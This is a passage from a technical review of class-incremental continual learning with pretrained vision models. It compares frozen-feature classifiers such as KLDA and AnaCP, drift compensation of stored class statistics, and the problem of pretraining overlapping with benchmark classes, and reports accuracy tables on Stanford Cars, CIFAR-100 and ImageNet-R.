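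For images, the shared covariance matters more than the kernel. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models, assigning each image to the nearest class mean gave 55.4% accuracy, LDA gave 87.2% and KLDA 86.4%. On CIFAR-100, the three methods gave 86.2%, 87.6% and 88.6%. Car models probably differ in directions where the features vary little, and a nearest-mean rule gives these directions too little weight.

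These results also show how much a probe's score can depend on how the probe is fitted. With frozen features from MoCo-v3, a different pretrained transformer, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent reached 42.0% on Stanford Cars. LDA, which is also linear, reached 69.7% on the same features.

### What frozen features cannot learn

If the frozen network gives wolves and foxes identical features, KLDA gives them identical transformed vectors too, and no later step can separate them. In practice, pretrained features are more likely to separate two classes weakly than not at all. MoCo-v3 was pretrained on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million images, and DINOv2 on 142 million images. On Stanford Cars, KLDA trails joint fine-tuning by 3.5 points with DINOv2 and 12.9 with MoCo-v3. On ImageNet-R, it trails by 11.0 points with DINOv2 and 16.6 with MoCo-v3.

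AnaCP narrows these gaps by fine-tuning the network on the first task, then freezing it and computing a projection that pulls each class towards a well-separated target. With MoCo-v3, it reached 78.7% on Stanford Cars, compared with 69.1% for KLDA and 82.0% for joint fine-tuning. But the projection can only rearrange what the frozen features contain. When Momeni and colleagues removed the projection in tests with DINOv2, accuracy fell by only one to one and a half points on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-R and Stanford Cars. Most of AnaCP's lead over KLDA on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R must therefore come from the other changes, including fine-tuning on the first task.

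In *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, Momeni and Liu (2025) defend frozen features. They argue that any change to shared features risks damaging old classes, and that separate features for each task give the same object several representations. When a foundation model lacks the features for some domain, they suggest training it on a large unlabelled collection from that domain before the sequence starts. This seems sensible for a hospital that knows it will be classifying X-rays, but it does not help a learner that cannot predict what it will need to recognise.

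In *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, Kim and Han (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet classes, then on the other 500 in five stages, with 20 stored images per old class. To test the features, they froze them after each stage and retrained the head on the full data for all 1,000 classes. The table gives the resulting accuracy on all 1,000 classes for some of their methods.

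| Method | Features after 500 classes | Features after all 1,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning with replay | 60.4% | 52.2% | −8.2 |
| LUCIR | 62.1% | 62.8% | +0.7 |
| POD | 62.9% | 62.6% | −0.3 |
| AFC | 62.9% | 62.9% | 0.0 |
| Dynamically expandable representations | 60.0% | 66.9% | +6.9 |
| Training on all classes so far | 60.4% | 70.8% | +10.4 |

LUCIR, POD and AFC limit forgetting by keeping new features close to the old ones, and they ended up with features hardly better than those they started with. SSIL and AANet changed by one point or less. LUCIR and AANet improved slightly on each new set of classes but soon lost the improvement, so their averages stayed flat. The only existing method with a large gain adds a new feature extractor at each stage, so it needs more and more computation.

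Kim and Han then froze the features after the first 500 classes and trained a separate set of output weights for each later stage. This reached 60.5% accuracy without any stored images, higher than every existing method they tested except the one that expands the network. Retraining the output weights on all the data would have raised accuracy only to 62.9%, but training the features on all the classes gave 70.8%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from features the network had never learned, rather than from output weights that were never trained on old and new classes together.

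### Adapting the network and correcting the statistics

A compromise between freezing a pretrained network and finetuning it freely is to let it change slowly and update the stored class statistics to match. Rao, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, store a mean and covariance for each class, as some methods for networks trained from scratch do. They estimate how the old classes have moved using images from the current task and 1,024 stored, unlabelled ImageNet images, called anchors.

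As in semantic drift compensation, the estimate is a weighted average of how far the features of these images moved. But instead of shifting only the class mean, the learner draws artificial features from each old class's stored Gaussian and shifts each one, h, separately. The weight of anchor a_i depends on its similarity to h:

p_i ∝ exp(cos(h, φ_old(a_i)) / 0.05)

An anchor with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to h gets about seven times the weight of one at 0.8. The learner uses only the 400 most similar anchors, then recomputes the class's mean and covariance from the shifted features. Rao and colleagues prove that the error stays small if nearby features move in similar ways and some anchors are close to the old classes.

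The table gives final accuracy after ten tasks for a vision transformer pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. Every row except the last uses the same kind of Gaussian classifier. Distillation here means penalising changes in the features of new images.

| Training of the network | Stanford Cars | CIFAR-100 | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, with random projection | 66.7% | 91.3% | 79.9% |
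| Finetuned | 46.8% | 77.3% | 66.6% |
| Finetuned, statistics corrected | 74.4% | 82.5% | 78.8% |
| Finetuned with distillation | 71.4% | 89.5% | 80.9% |
| Finetuned with distillation, statistics corrected | 82.5% | 90.9% | 85.2% |
| Joint training | 86.8% | 93.6% | 88.1% |

On Stanford Cars, correcting the statistics of the plainly finetuned network recovers almost 28 points without changing its features, so that much of the apparent forgetting came from outdated statistics for the old classes. The best version in the table beats the frozen network by about 16 points on Stanford Cars, where general features miss fine details, but does not beat it on CIFAR-100.

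The correction helps much less when the network changes less. When Rao and colleagues trained only small added modules, again with distillation, the correction raised the four-dataset average only from 84.7% to 84.8%. The anchors may also make the problem easier than it would be in an unfamiliar domain. ImageNet contains many birds and vehicles, so some anchors probably resemble the old classes in these tests.

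### Whether pretraining already covered the "new" classes

A network pretrained on ImageNet may already have learned the classes that a benchmark later presents as new. Its resistance to forgetting would then come partly from pretraining. ImageNet shares birds with CUB200, as mentioned earlier, and many animals and objects with CIFAR-100.

A network can learn a test class during pretraining even if it never sees the test images. *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) reports no overlap between ImageNet-21K and the test images of CIFAR-10 or CUB200, but a network can learn what a sparrow looks like from other photographs. *Miles* (2026) argues that its six test datasets, including ImageNet-R, avoid leakage because they are not in the pretraining data. But ImageNet-R shows ImageNet's own classes in other styles, as *When Prompt-based Incremental Learning Does Not Meet Strong Pretraining* (2023) points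 out.

The KLDA and AnaCP studies use DINOv2 because it was trained without labels and so cannot have learned the class names. DINOv2 may still have seen many pictures of the same kinds of object and formed features that separate them. Using DINOv2 is a fair way to test whether a learner can add labels to existing features, but it does not test learning about unfamiliar objects.

*Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) describes a stricter control. It uses a vision transformer pretrained only on the 611 ImageNet classes that do not resemble the test classes, as BUILD, ROW and TPL do. Averaged over five experiments, final accuracy rose from 46.9% without pretraining to 66.9% with it for DER++, and from 32.4% to 68.3% for PASS, which stores no images. Pretraining can therefore help a great deal without covering the test classes. However, the pretrained versions also froze the transformer and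 trained only small modules and normalisation layers, so some of the gain may come from changing fewer weights.

Lin and colleagues report almost no forgetting with this pretraining, but their masks would have prevented most of it anyway. Kim and Han's frozen network provides separate evidence, because it learned its features from 500 classes that included none of the 500 added later. However, ImageNet has many closely related classes, such as dog breeds, that could be split between the two sets.

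None of these controls measures deep forgetting. A direct test would be to finetune the 611-class network without replay and compare it with a copy that had skipped one task, following the method of Hess and colleagues.
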